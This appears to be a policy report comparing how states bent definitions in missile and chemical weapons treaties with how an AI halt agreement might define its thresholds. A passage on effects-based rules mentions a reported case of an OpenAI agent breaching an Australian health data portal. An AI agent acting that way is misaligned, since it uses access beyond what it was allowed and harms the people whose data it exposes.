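The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Its most disputed item was the SS-23, a recently deployed Soviet missile that fell below that range by the official figures. The Soviet army called it Oka and had tested it only to 400 kilometers.

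In Moscow in April 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to include the SS-23 missile in the INF Treaty. The United States had no comparable missiles. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shultz insisted on the right to match whatever the Soviet Union kept, and the Soviets answered that the number should be zero. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, report that Shultz also warned that the United States would have to deploy similar systems in Europe if the SS-23 did not count, and Gorbachev agreed to include the missile.

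Gorbachev's generals were furious. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff and a leading arms control negotiator, joined the meeting only after Gorbachev had made the concession. The defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, called it a "state crime." Gorbachev replaced him in May, after a West German amateur pilot flew through Soviet air defenses and landed beside Red Square. The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of the missiles.

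The generals argued publicly that the SS-23 could not fly 500 kilometers. Savranskaya and Blanton found an October 1987 document that gives its true range as up to 600 kilometers in a modified version. Its drafters proposed hiding this from the Americans and continuing to describe the SS-23 as a 400-kilometer missile. Since Gorbachev had already conceded the SS-23, they also proposed lowering the treaty's floor to 400 kilometers to cover the Lance-2, an American missile then under development. The document is unusually clear evidence of a self-serving definition. The final treaty kept the floor at 500 kilometers.

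The treaty measures the range of most ballistic missiles by the longest distance they have flown in tests. That rule would have excluded the SS-23, so Article III, in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), lists it by name as a shorter-range missile, whatever its test record. Other boundaries mattered less. In July, a White House paper by Brooks (1987) still put the top of the shorter-range class at about 1,800 kilometers. The treaty set it at 1,000, but both governments were giving up the missiles on either side of that line.

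The superpowers also disagreed about whose weapons West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles were, because the United States owned their nuclear warheads. Moscow wanted the treaty to include the warheads, while Washington replied that it covered only American and Soviet systems. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute on August 26 by promising, outside the treaty, to dismantle the missiles if the superpowers scrapped theirs. A Chinese model that runs on rented chips in Malaysia would raise a similar question, and the host government might have to settle it with its own promise.

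For decades, engineers could aim for ranges just below the treaty's 500-kilometer floor. Russia later deployed the Iskander, a successor to the SS-23, with a declared range below 500 kilometers. In 2014 the State Department found that Russia had broken the treaty by testing, possessing or producing a cruise missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2016). Russia later displayed the missile and gave its range as 480 kilometers. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on August 2, 2019.

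Range limits, like compute thresholds, give lawyers one number to compare with a limit and encourage designers to stop just short of it, as Nvidia did with the A800. Negotiators could also copy Article III and name the models that an AI agreement covers. That would end disputes over whether those models had crossed the line, but it would not help with models built later. A rule that counts only what a weapon has done in tests would be worse for AI, because a developer could stay below the threshold by not testing its model.

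### Missile defenses and "other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 severely limited defenses against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither superpower would start a nuclear war if both remained vulnerable. It defined an ABM system as one built to counter strategic ballistic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. It also banned developing or testing space-based systems. Under an accompanying text, Agreed Statement D, the parties would discuss specific limits if anyone created defenses "based on other physical principles," such as lasers.

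In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to build a missile defense in space called the Strategic Defense Initiative, announced a new interpretation of the ABM Treaty. State Department lawyers argued that "currently consisting of" limited the treaty's definition of an ABM system to 1972 technology. On their reading, the ban on testing in space did not apply to lasers, and Agreed Statement D barred only deploying them without further talks. Critics, led in the Senate by Sam Nunn, answered that the definition covered anything built to stop a strategic missile and that "currently" merely introduced examples.

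The new reading served the American program so directly that the motive is hard to doubt, but the administration could point to real ambiguity in the text. The administration said it would follow the traditional interpretation in practice but claimed the right to abandon it. Moscow wanted to confine testing to the laboratory, which led to arguments about what counted as a laboratory. In April 1987, Gorbachev offered Shultz a revised Soviet definition of laboratory testing (National Security Archive, 2019). The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional interpretation in 1993.

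By then the two countries were also arguing over the word "strategic." The treaty let them build defenses against short-range missiles but prohibited giving those defenses the ability to counter strategic ones, and it did not define which missiles were strategic. After Iraq fired Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War, Washington wanted better defenses for its troops. It proposed to classify a defense by the targets used to test it. Moscow wanted to limit the interceptor's speed as well, because it feared that a fast interceptor could also stop Russian long-range missiles.

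The agreements that the two countries signed with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in September 1997 used both measures. A defense whose interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometers a second was legal as long as nobody tested it against a target missile that flew faster than 5 kilometers a second or farther than 3,500 kilometers. Long-range missiles reach about 7 kilometers a second. The same target limits applied to defenses with faster interceptors, but the parties could not agree that these systems were automatically legal, so each government would judge whether its own were legal and consult the others.

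The 3-kilometer-per-second limit allowed THAAD, the main American land-based system then under development, but left the status of a faster naval system unresolved. Russia got a limit that did not stop the programs Washington most wanted, and the United States accepted uncertainty about a future one. Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to abandon the ABM Treaty. The Russian parliament approved them in 2000 and made another arms treaty, START II, conditional on the United States ratifying them. The agreements became moot when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

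An AI agreement would probably define training by the methods companies use when diplomats draft it. A word like "currently" could let a government argue that a new method of improving models is not training. Copying the rule about test targets would also be risky. METR's tests become unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so a treaty that classified models by the hardest tasks they had been reliably tested on might never classify a stronger model correctly.

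### Where missiles and models differ

The INF Treaty led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles. Inspectors could count them, watch crews destroy them and check what left the gates of a factory in Votkinsk. An AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, so an inspector who saw a company delete one copy would learn nothing about the others. Compute thresholds resemble missile limits more closely than capability triggers do because chips are physical objects, but inspectors could not tell from a chip count what the owners had built with them.

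A missile's range depends on its engine, fuel and payload. Engineers can extend it, as they did with the SS-23, but they usually need new hardware and flight tests that satellites and radars can observe. AI developers can improve a finished model by refining it or connecting it to better tools, without doing anything outsiders can see. A laboratory could therefore certify in March that a model is below the threshold, and a customer could raise its capabilities above it in June. The closest nuclear parallel is the Backfire bomber with its refueling equipment, which negotiators never managed to fit into their definition.

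AI capabilities could also change a great deal during negotiations, whereas the physics of a nuclear explosion stayed the same throughout the test-ban talks, which lasted from January 1994 to September 1996. UK AISI estimated from METR's data that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 250-fold during talks of the same length. By the last session, both countries could have far exceeded a pass mark that looked distant in the first.

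The superpowers could also accept an imperfect definition because each had enough weapons to destroy the other. Even with 200 uncounted bombers, the Soviet Union could not escape American retaliation. Daley warns that an AI race might offer no similar reason for restraint, since one side might gain a lasting monopoly. If governments believed that, they would fight much harder over a few months' lead in crossing a threshold than Washington and Moscow fought over the Backfire bomber.

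## How did states fight over definitions in chemical weapons treaties?

Diplomats trying to ban chemical weapons had to deal with substances that factories and police use every day. The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbids the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of bacteriological weapons, and governments argued for half a century over whether "other" included tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, instead defined a chemical weapon by its intended use. That approach is tempting for an AI agreement because AI systems also have both peaceful and harmful uses.

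### "Other gases"

The drafters of 1925 had reason to want a broad phrase. At The Hague in 1899, governments had renounced "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases." Bunn (1969), in *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*, recounted how armies in the First World War got around each part of that wording. At Ypres in 1915, the Germans released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. The French fired tear gas, which they said was neither asphyxiating nor deleterious. One German shell also scattered shrapnel, so spreading gas was not its "sole object."

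Bunn, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, traced the Geneva wording back to the Versailles Treaty of 1919. Military experts had proposed a ban on "similar" gases, and a drafting committee changed the English word to "other" while the French text kept *similaires*. Bunn found no sign that the leaders who approved the treaty noticed. "Similar" suggests gases that injure people about as badly as poison does, whereas "other" could mean any gas.

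At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, negotiators could have chosen clearer wording. A committee advising the American delegation recommended banning gases "whether toxic or nontoxic," and a US Navy board mentioned tear gas by name. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed the Versailles phrase instead. Another American delegate, Elihu Root, explained that between 30 and 40 powers had already agreed to it. France never ratified the Washington treaty because it disliked the provisions on submarines, but the 1925 Geneva Protocol reused the phrase.

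The Geneva Protocol began as an American proposal to ban exports of poison gas. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Zanders (2025) writes that the American delegate admitted this would stop countries without a chemical industry from equipping themselves while producers kept what they had. Brazil's delegate called that an enormous disadvantage for the non-producers. Italy's delegate said that a trade ban without a ban on use would favor the gas-producing powers. The conference dropped the export ban and prohibited use instead, leaving every state free to make and store gas. A halt agreement that restricted chip exports would draw the same complaint from any country that cannot make its own chips.

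In 1930 Britain asked other governments to settle the meaning of "other gases" in the Geneva Protocol and said it thought the term included tear gas. France and ten more states agreed, some because they doubted that anyone could separate lethal from nonlethal gases in practice. The United States, which had not joined the Protocol, was the only state to disagree openly. Its delegate argued that governments would hesitate to give up the wartime use of agents that they used on their own populations in peacetime. Most of the 27 governments present said nothing, and the question stayed open.

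### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

American forces used tear gas widely in Southeast Asia from 1965 and sprayed herbicides to clear vegetation that gave the enemy cover. In 1966 Hungary charged at the United Nations that both practices broke the Geneva Protocol. The United States replied that the Protocol did not cover nontoxic gases or herbicides. It judged a gas by whether governments around the world commonly used it to control riots by their own people.

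Bunn thought this test was reasonably precise, since more than 50 countries used the two main tear gases, CN and CS, against rioters and criminals. But American practice went beyond it. Troops also used adamsite, which makes people vomit and is not a common police weapon. Washington had justified the gas as a way to save lives, but helicopters dropped tear gas grenades on enemy strongholds and bombers followed with high explosives. Herbicide use went beyond weed control when spraying spread from roadsides to rice crops.

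In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted by 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that international law prohibited the use of all chemical agents in international armed conflicts. Only Australia and Portugal voted with the United States, whose representative objected that the Assembly should not interpret treaties by resolution. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* records that Britain then partly changed its position. In February 1970 its foreign secretary said that the Protocol still covered tear gas but not CS, which he described as harmless to people, unlike older tear gases. Police in Northern Ireland had started using CS the previous summer. The timing makes the exception look self-serving, though CS is less toxic than the gases Britain had in mind in 1930.

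American officials weighed the definition in private in 1971. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's secret *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925* examined whether the military value of keeping the option to use tear gas and herbicides outweighed the political cost. It described a North Vietnamese regiment that had held out for two days against ground assaults, artillery and B-52 bombers. Two helicopter loads of CS grenades dislodged it, and American troops took the position in two hours with two casualties.

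However, 51 parties to the Protocol had voted against the narrow American reading, and the officials expected the International Court of Justice to reject it too, at least on tear gas. Many parties had reserved the right to retaliate with gas if an enemy used it first, so an opponent could treat American use of tear gas as permission to use a deadlier gas. The group noted that tear gas might give no advantage against the Soviet Union or China, whose troops had masks. The narrow reading was mainly useful against poorly equipped opponents.

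Washington's reading served its interests in Vietnam, but American diplomats had already argued for it in 1930, when the United States was not fighting such a war.

President Gerald Ford ended the standoff with the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee had refused to approve the Geneva Protocol on the administration's terms. He kept the narrow definition, which excluded herbicides and riot control agents, but renounced their first use in war as national policy, with exceptions. The United States could still use herbicides around its bases, and riot control agents to save lives, for example in rescuing downed aircrews, controlling rioting prisoners or separating attackers from civilians they were using as a screen. The Senate approved the Protocol unanimously in December 1974. When senators asked whether a later president could widen the exceptions, the head of the arms control agency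 said there was no formal legal obstacle, but the political consequences would be severe.

### Why a toxicity limit was not enough

Experts doubted from the start that a numerical threshold could separate tear gas from deadlier gases. According to Zanders, those at the Washington conference concluded that gases could not be limited on the basis of their effects on people. In 1924 the French professor André Mayer told the League of Nations that tear gases also kill in large enough quantities, so ranking chemicals by the severity of their symptoms would be a mistake.

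Negotiators returned to toxicity thresholds when talks on a full ban began in Geneva. The draft treaty that Vice President George H. W. Bush presented there in 1984 called a chemical "super-toxic lethal" if half the test animals died from a dose of 0.5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight, injected under the skin. For a 70-kilogram adult who reacted as the animals did, that would be 35 milligrams. A second class covered higher doses, up to 10 milligrams per kilogram. Experts also had to agree on a standard test procedure, because the result depends on the species and on how the animal receives the dose. AI evaluations raise the same difficulty, because their results depend on how the evaluator elicits a model's capabilities.

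A toxicity limit alone would have missed several kinds of weapon and caught some things that are not weapons:

- **Binary weapons.** The United States had developed an artillery shell that carried two chemicals, each far less toxic than sarin, and mixed them into sarin in flight. One of the two was ordinary isopropyl alcohol.
- **Incapacitating agents.** BZ, which causes confusion and hallucinations, disables people at a small fraction of the dose that kills them, so a test based on deaths rates it as fairly safe.
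- **Industrial gases.** Phosgene is much less toxic than nerve agents but caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War. Companies use it to make plastics.
- **Medicines.** Botulinum toxin, among the most poisonous substances known, is also a common treatment for muscle spasms.

For these reasons the 1984 draft did not rely on toxicity alone. It also asked what a chemical was for.

### Purpose, and then a list

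The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. This is called the general-purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

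The treaty defines a "toxic chemical" as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. This covers chlorine, even though the treaty does not list it. Chlorine is legal when used to treat water, but it is a chemical weapon when a helicopter drops a cylinder of it on a town. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used it that way.

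The CWC lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check, but the ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

| Schedule | What is on it | Examples | Yearly amount above which declaration is generally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 grams in total for a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory |
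| 2 | Chemicals with weapons uses and smaller-scale peaceful ones | BZ; PFIB, a toxic gas; thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kilogram of BZ, 100 kilograms of PFIB, 1 tonne of thiodiglycol |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes |

The limit for phosgene is 30,000 times the limit for BZ, because the limits depend on how much of each chemical an honest company might need as well as how dangerous it is. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year must generally declare themselves too, so inspectors can look at factories that could switch to making weapons even if they have never made a listed chemical.

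The definition of a chemical weapons production facility goes back to 1 January 1946 and includes equipment that made more than a tonne a year of any chemical with no peaceful use on that scale. It excludes plants where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work and makes up no more than 3 percent of output, provided that inspectors have access. The CWC required every state with a stockpile to destroy it, so negotiators did not have to argue over a cut-off date like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs.

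### What the chemical industry got

The American chemical industry helped keep the United States out of the Geneva Protocol. Bunn describes how the Army's Chemical Warfare Service enlisted chemical companies, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups to oppose it in 1926, and the Senate did not vote on it. By the late 1980s the industry had changed sides. Company representatives met officials from dozens of countries in Canberra in 1989, firms let governments rehearse inspections in their plants, and trade associations advised negotiators on how companies handled each chemical.

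A treaty was coming anyway, and chemical firms preferred to help write it and protect their trade secrets. They also gave up very little, since sarin has almost no commercial market. By 1997 the main American trade association was warning that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it restricts trade with countries that haven't joined.

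Governments did not agree until 2009 on how dilute a Schedule 2 chemical must be before a company could ignore it. This mattered to makers of nonstick plastics, whose process can produce the Schedule 2 chemical PFIB as a by-product. Before the agreement, each government could apply its own cut-off, so two identical factories could face different duties in different countries. The agreement exempted mixtures with 1 percent or less of the most dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, and those with up to 10 percent if the yearly amount was small.

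Under a percentage rule, a factory that produced 400 tonnes a year of a mixture with 0.9 percent PFIB would not have to report it, even though the mixture would contain 3.6 tonnes of the gas, 36 times the amount that normally requires a declaration. The exemption exists because the gas in such a mixture is too dilute to use as it is. An AI agreement that ignored small training runs would face a similar problem if a developer could combine the results.

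### Banned in war, allowed for police

Tear gas fits the CWC's definition of a toxic chemical because it temporarily incapacitates people, so negotiators had to decide again what to do about it. The United States wanted to keep the uses in Ford's order, such as rescuing aircrews. Most other delegations, including close American allies, wanted to ban tear gas in war entirely because they worried that soldiers under fire would not be able to tell it from a lethal agent.

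The Chemical Weapons Convention's compromise on riot control agents bans one use without banning the chemicals. In the text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, Article I commits the parties not to use these agents "as a method of warfare," wording that had already appeared in a Conference on Disarmament draft. Article II defines the agents as chemicals not listed in the treaty's schedules that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. It also permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes." The treaty defines neither "method of warfare" nor "law enforcement."

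The Chemical Weapons Convention mentions herbicides only in its preamble, which recognizes that other international law prohibits them as a method of warfare. Its definition of a toxic chemical covers harm to people and animals but not plants. States that wanted a ban could point to the preamble, and the articles gave the United States no new duty on herbicides.

The president and the Senate soon disagreed about what the treaty banned. In 1994 President Bill Clinton told the Senate that, on the current international understanding, the ban covered using tear gas to rescue downed aircrews in a war, even for humanitarian reasons. The Senate made its approval in 1997 conditional on keeping Ford's order, which allows tear gas in such rescues. The Trench's *'Tear-gas'* quotes the order, which requires the president's advance approval, and explains that the Senate's condition bars the president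 from changing the policy. The United States therefore joined the treaty with an interpretation that, according to its own president, most other parties did not share.

### The Moscow theater and the 2021 vote

The phrase "law enforcement" caused a more serious dispute. In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theater. Russian special forces pumped in an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system, then stormed the building. According to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*, the chemicals killed 125 hostages.

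Russian officials said the chemical was based on fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. It was not a riot control agent, since its effects did not disappear quickly, and fentanyl was not on any of the treaty's schedules. But both sides could argue from the treaty's text. Russia could say that its forces were freeing hostages on its own territory, which most people would call law enforcement. Other states could answer that a drug whose lethal dose is so close to the dose that causes sleep was the wrong "type" for that purpose.

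The parties took 19 years to respond. In December 2021, after a proposal by Australia, the United States and Switzerland, they adopted the decision printed in OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Under the decision, the use of such aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. It had 52 co-sponsors (OPCW, 2021) and passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it.

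Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision did not name the chemicals it covered, according to TASS. He said about 10,000 such substances had uses in agriculture, medicine and other fields. His objection has some merit, but the decision restricts spraying the chemicals at people, not making or selling them. The U.S. Department of State later acknowledged that concern about Russian and Iranian work on these chemicals for offensive purposes partly motivated the American effort.

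In 1969 the United States objected when a majority interpreted a chemical weapons treaty against its wishes, but in 2021 it organized the majority itself. The cases differ legally because the 2021 vote took place among the treaty's members, in the treaty's own conference. In both cases, the country whose practice was being criticized wanted the narrower reading.

### Which nerve agents to list

In March 2018, somebody poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed in secret. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after finding a perfume bottle containing the same kind of poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

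The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not originally include any Novichok agents. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about the Novichok program by the 1990s but did not raise it in the negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and telling other countries about a new class of nerve agents. Similarly, a government that found a dangerous capability in a rival's model, or in one of its own, might leave it out of an AI treaty to avoid revealing what it knew.

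Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two Novichok families to Schedule 1 in October 2018. Russia objected and proposed its own list in November. AFP's *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first* (2019) reported that Russia said the United States had developed the chemicals on the Russian list.

| Chemicals | Western proposal | Russian proposal | Result in November 2019 |
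|---|---|---|---|
| First Novichok family (fluorophosphonates with amidine branches) | Whole family | Some members | Whole family listed |
| Second Novichok family (fluorophosphates with amidine branches), which includes the agent reportedly used in Salisbury | Whole family | Some members | Whole family listed |
| One further Novichok, with a guanidine branch | Not covered | Covered | Listed |
| Two families of carbamates, which the United States studied in the Cold War but never made into weapons | Not covered | Covered | Listed |
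| A further group that some sources describe as Novichoks | Not covered | Covered | Dropped |

Each side proposed listing chemicals from the other's past research. Russia called the Western proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and one of its chemicals "theoretical," the Arms Control Association reported. Russia's first version would have listed fewer of the Soviet agents, which looks self-serving, but its proposal had some technical merit. OPCW staff found that the carbamates met the criteria for Schedule 1, although the last group of chemicals Russia proposed did not. Some of the carbamates reportedly match VX in strength.

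Russia dropped the last group in September 2019 and, according to Costanzi Research, replaced its partial versions of the two Novichok families with the Western wording. The parties then approved both proposals by consensus. They could compromise by combining the lists, since listing a chemical that nobody sells does little harm to business. The US Commerce Department had still asked companies whether the additions would hurt legitimate business.

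The resulting schedules have gaps. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the third row of the table covers only a single chemical, so a chemist could make a close variant that isn't listed. Another Novichok family and many carbamates also remain off the schedules. The timing helped states with something to hide, because they did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the change took effect in June 2020. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the Shikhany center, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated.

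The Salisbury attack was still illegal, because the general-purpose criterion had banned Novichoks as weapons since the treaty took effect in 1997, 23 years before anyone had to declare them.

### What a purpose-based rule could do for AI

A definition based on purpose is much harder to evade than a list or a numerical limit. Engineers can design a chip or a missile to fall just below a limit, but a new poison made to kill people is still covered, whatever its chemistry. Likewise, a rule against AI systems "intended" for attacks on power grids would still apply if developers invented a new way to train them.

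The criterion works for chemicals partly because the type and quantity often reveal the purpose. Five tonnes of VX, for example, is far more than research requires. An AI model's purpose is much harder to infer, because the same weights can help a bank find flaws in its software and help a thief exploit them, and a user can change the purpose from one request to the next.

Exemptions would also matter more than they do for chemicals. If an AI agreement permitted "defensive" hacking, American agencies could describe much of their offensive work as defensive. If it permitted systems for keeping public order, China could describe surveillance and persuasion systems that way. The Moscow case shows how far a government can stretch an undefined term, but these AI examples are speculation, since nobody has drafted such a clause for negotiation.

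A halt also needs a date on which a developer crosses the threshold. The CWC has no equivalent, because its ban applies to each member from the day it joins. Investigators usually ask about purpose after a suspicious discovery or an attack, as in Salisbury, and then decide whether someone broke the rule. A halt threshold would have to stop a developer before the harm, at a moment both governments could identify, and a company is unlikely to announce that its model now has a forbidden purpose.

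Under a national halt based on purpose, the order in which countries crossed the threshold would depend on who accused whom and who judged the accusation. In a large organization like the OPCW, the country with more allies could win the vote, as the United States did in 2021, but neither country could win in a council of only the United States and China.

The CWC's quantity thresholds would be easier to borrow. A company that makes 31 tonnes of phosgene breaks no rule but must report it. A compute threshold could work the same way, much as it does in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Inspectors would still need a list of capabilities to decide when to order a halt, and that list could go out of date much faster than a list of poisons. The Novichok amendment took effect more than 19 months after the first proposal, and at their recent pace AI models would improve a great deal in that time.

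## What would make a definition harder to bend to one state's advantage?

A delegation gains from a self-serving definition only if the wording changes which state crosses the threshold first and crossing first is a disadvantage. Including several triggers in an agreement can make that order harder to change, and halting all states together or gradually can make it matter less. No AI treaty has used any of these remedies, so the evidence comes mostly from other treaties, and the worked examples use invented numbers.

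### Baskets of triggers

A treaty could list several capabilities and set how many of them a model must reach before a halt. A state would cross the threshold when it reached its first listed capability if the treaty required only one, and when it reached its last if the treaty required all of them.

Suppose a leading state and a follower would reach four pass marks in these months:

| Capability | Leader | Follower |
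|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Month 6 | Month 13 |
| Help with biological weapons | Month 10 | Month 15 |
| Automated AI research | Month 12 | Month 19 |
| Persuasion | Month 20 | Month 9 |

The leader's delegation then wins a higher pass mark for hacking, which delays both states by 10 months in that field. The effect depends on how many capabilities the treaty requires:

| Capabilities needed for a halt | Who crosses first with the original marks | Who crosses first with the higher hacking mark |
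|---|---|---|
| Any one | Leader, by 3 months | Follower, by 1 month |
| Any two | Leader, by 3 months | Leader, by 3 months |
| Any three | Leader, by 3 months | Leader, by 3 months |
| All four | Follower, by 1 month | Leader, by 3 months |

Under a national halt, the higher mark gives the leader what it wanted if one capability is enough, and backfires if the treaty requires all four. If the treaty requires two or three, the higher mark doesn't change the order in which states halt, because a state's second or third success depends on several marks. A delegation would have to win several arguments over scoring to change that order.

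Requiring all four has a worse weakness, because a single item that no model can reach would prevent the treaty from triggering any halt. A company could also avoid a halt by keeping its model weak on one item, for example by leaving biology papers out of its training data.

A basket of skills might change little with real models. The best American models lead or tie in every software skill that testers have compared, so a list of those skills would stop an American developer first under all four rules. Delegations would argue over what goes on the list. China would probably ask to include persuasion, and its fear of AI persuasion looks sincere. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned in a September article in a state-run magazine that foreigners could use AI to manipulate information and destabilize Chinese society, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears,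 China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. He also warned of cheaper cyberattacks, a fear that Americans share.

A definition that uses a basket of tests must also say whether one model has to pass every required test. If two American companies each passed a different test, it would be unclear whether the United States had crossed the threshold under an "any two" rule. Counting the companies' results together would hurt the country with more leading companies.

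The best argument against requiring more than one dangerous capability to trigger a halt is that a model that could help an amateur start an epidemic is dangerous enough to stop even if it can't hack anything. Negotiators could let one capability trigger a halt if it threatened mass death and require two for everything else, but each delegation would then want its rival's strongest field counted as a mass-death threat.

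### Defining the target or the effect

A treaty could describe what an AI system must not do to others, without naming a benchmark. In September, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals of this kind, which The Straits Times covered in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, and protections for energy, finance and health care.

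These rules don't depend on who has the better model, because any system that attacks a nuclear command network breaks them, whether it is weak or strong. They also leave test designers nothing to adjust. Jiang still thought the wording could be abused, and asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments could not use the same phrase to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

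The United States and China have tried a rule based on purpose before. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly support it. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, so the same break-in could be allowed or forbidden depending on how the stolen files were used. Yang and Zhang, in *防止一场人工智能世界大战*, an article for a Singapore newspaper, write that security companies afterwards recorded far fewer attacks by groups in China, but that the decline had begun well before the agreement and may reflect a reorganization of China's military and cyber agencies. The episode is therefore weak evidence that wording based on purpose restrains anyone.

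Wording based on effects has a better precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments opened for signature a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident if the release might cross a border and be of "radiological safety significance" to another state. The convention sets no numerical threshold for significance. Negotiators finished quickly, partly because having more accidents gave no state a competitive advantage, and partly because notifying others is much less of a burden on a government than a halt would be.

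If an accident's effects stay at home, effects-based wording might favor the country that hides its accidents better. When the effects cross a border, the victim can report them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that Australia, not OpenAI's own government, said that one of the company's agents had breached a health data portal there. A rule limited to effects abroad would therefore depend less on each government's honesty about its own companies.

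An effects-based definition would work badly as a halt threshold because it takes effect after the damage. Investigators would also have to decide who was responsible, as with the general-purpose criterion for chemical weapons. Yang and Zhang warn that the United States and China may be unable to tell a deliberate attack from an accident, which could give cover to a deliberate attacker. If somebody ran a published Chinese model on a computer in a third country, Beijing could deny responsibility with some justification. An American company that ran its own model on its own servers could not, so effects-based wording might burden American companies more.

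### Halting together

Under a collective halt, no state gains months of solo progress because its rival crossed the threshold first, as the example of states A and B showed. But all states stop where they are, so a state that was behind stays behind.

In September, after the heads of three American AI companies spoke in favor of moderating frontier development, China Daily called the proposed voluntary slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A treaty that China helped to write would address the complaint about who sets the rules, but not the complaint about American dominance.

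Beijing might find it awkward to object in a negotiation that a halt would freeze China in second place, because it would have to admit that China is second. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li Yan, who directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), writes that China and the United States are running side by side and are at the same stage of development. If that were so, China would lose no ground to the United States in a collective halt.

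The American lead is also small enough to make a freeze unattractive to China. Chris McGuire told a panel in the fall that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, VOA reported. A government that believes it can catch up would expect to lose more from a collective halt than one that had given up.

Negotiators could compromise between the national and the collective halt. For instance, once one developer crossed the threshold, the treaty could stop it immediately and everyone else three months later. The follower could then work alone for at most three months, however the trigger was worded. Under a national halt, it could work alone until it reached the threshold itself, which at today's average gap would take about seven months. The three-month delay would still let it recover some of the distance, though less than three months' worth if it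 depends on copying the leader.

Washington could object that those three months would be the most dangerous, because the deadline would give the follower a strong incentive to neglect safety. That objection is strong if the threshold marks real danger. Setting the threshold well below the dangerous level would weaken the objection, but would also require both countries to stop earlier.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

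People find it easier to agree on fair rules when they can't tell whom the rules will favor. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of constitutions on this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A voter knows whether he will pay a particular tax, but when he chooses the rule for deciding all future taxes, he doesn't know whether he will usually be in the majority or the minority. He therefore has a reason to choose a rule he could live with in either position. Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan later called this the "veil of uncertainty."

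Oran Young, a political scientist who studied environmental agreements, applied the idea to international bargaining in 1989. He argued that states find it easier to agree on rules that cover many issues over many years, because they often can't work out how those rules will affect them. He also thought that an outside shock, such as a disaster, could push them to settle, and that an arrangement had to look fair to every party whose consent it needed.

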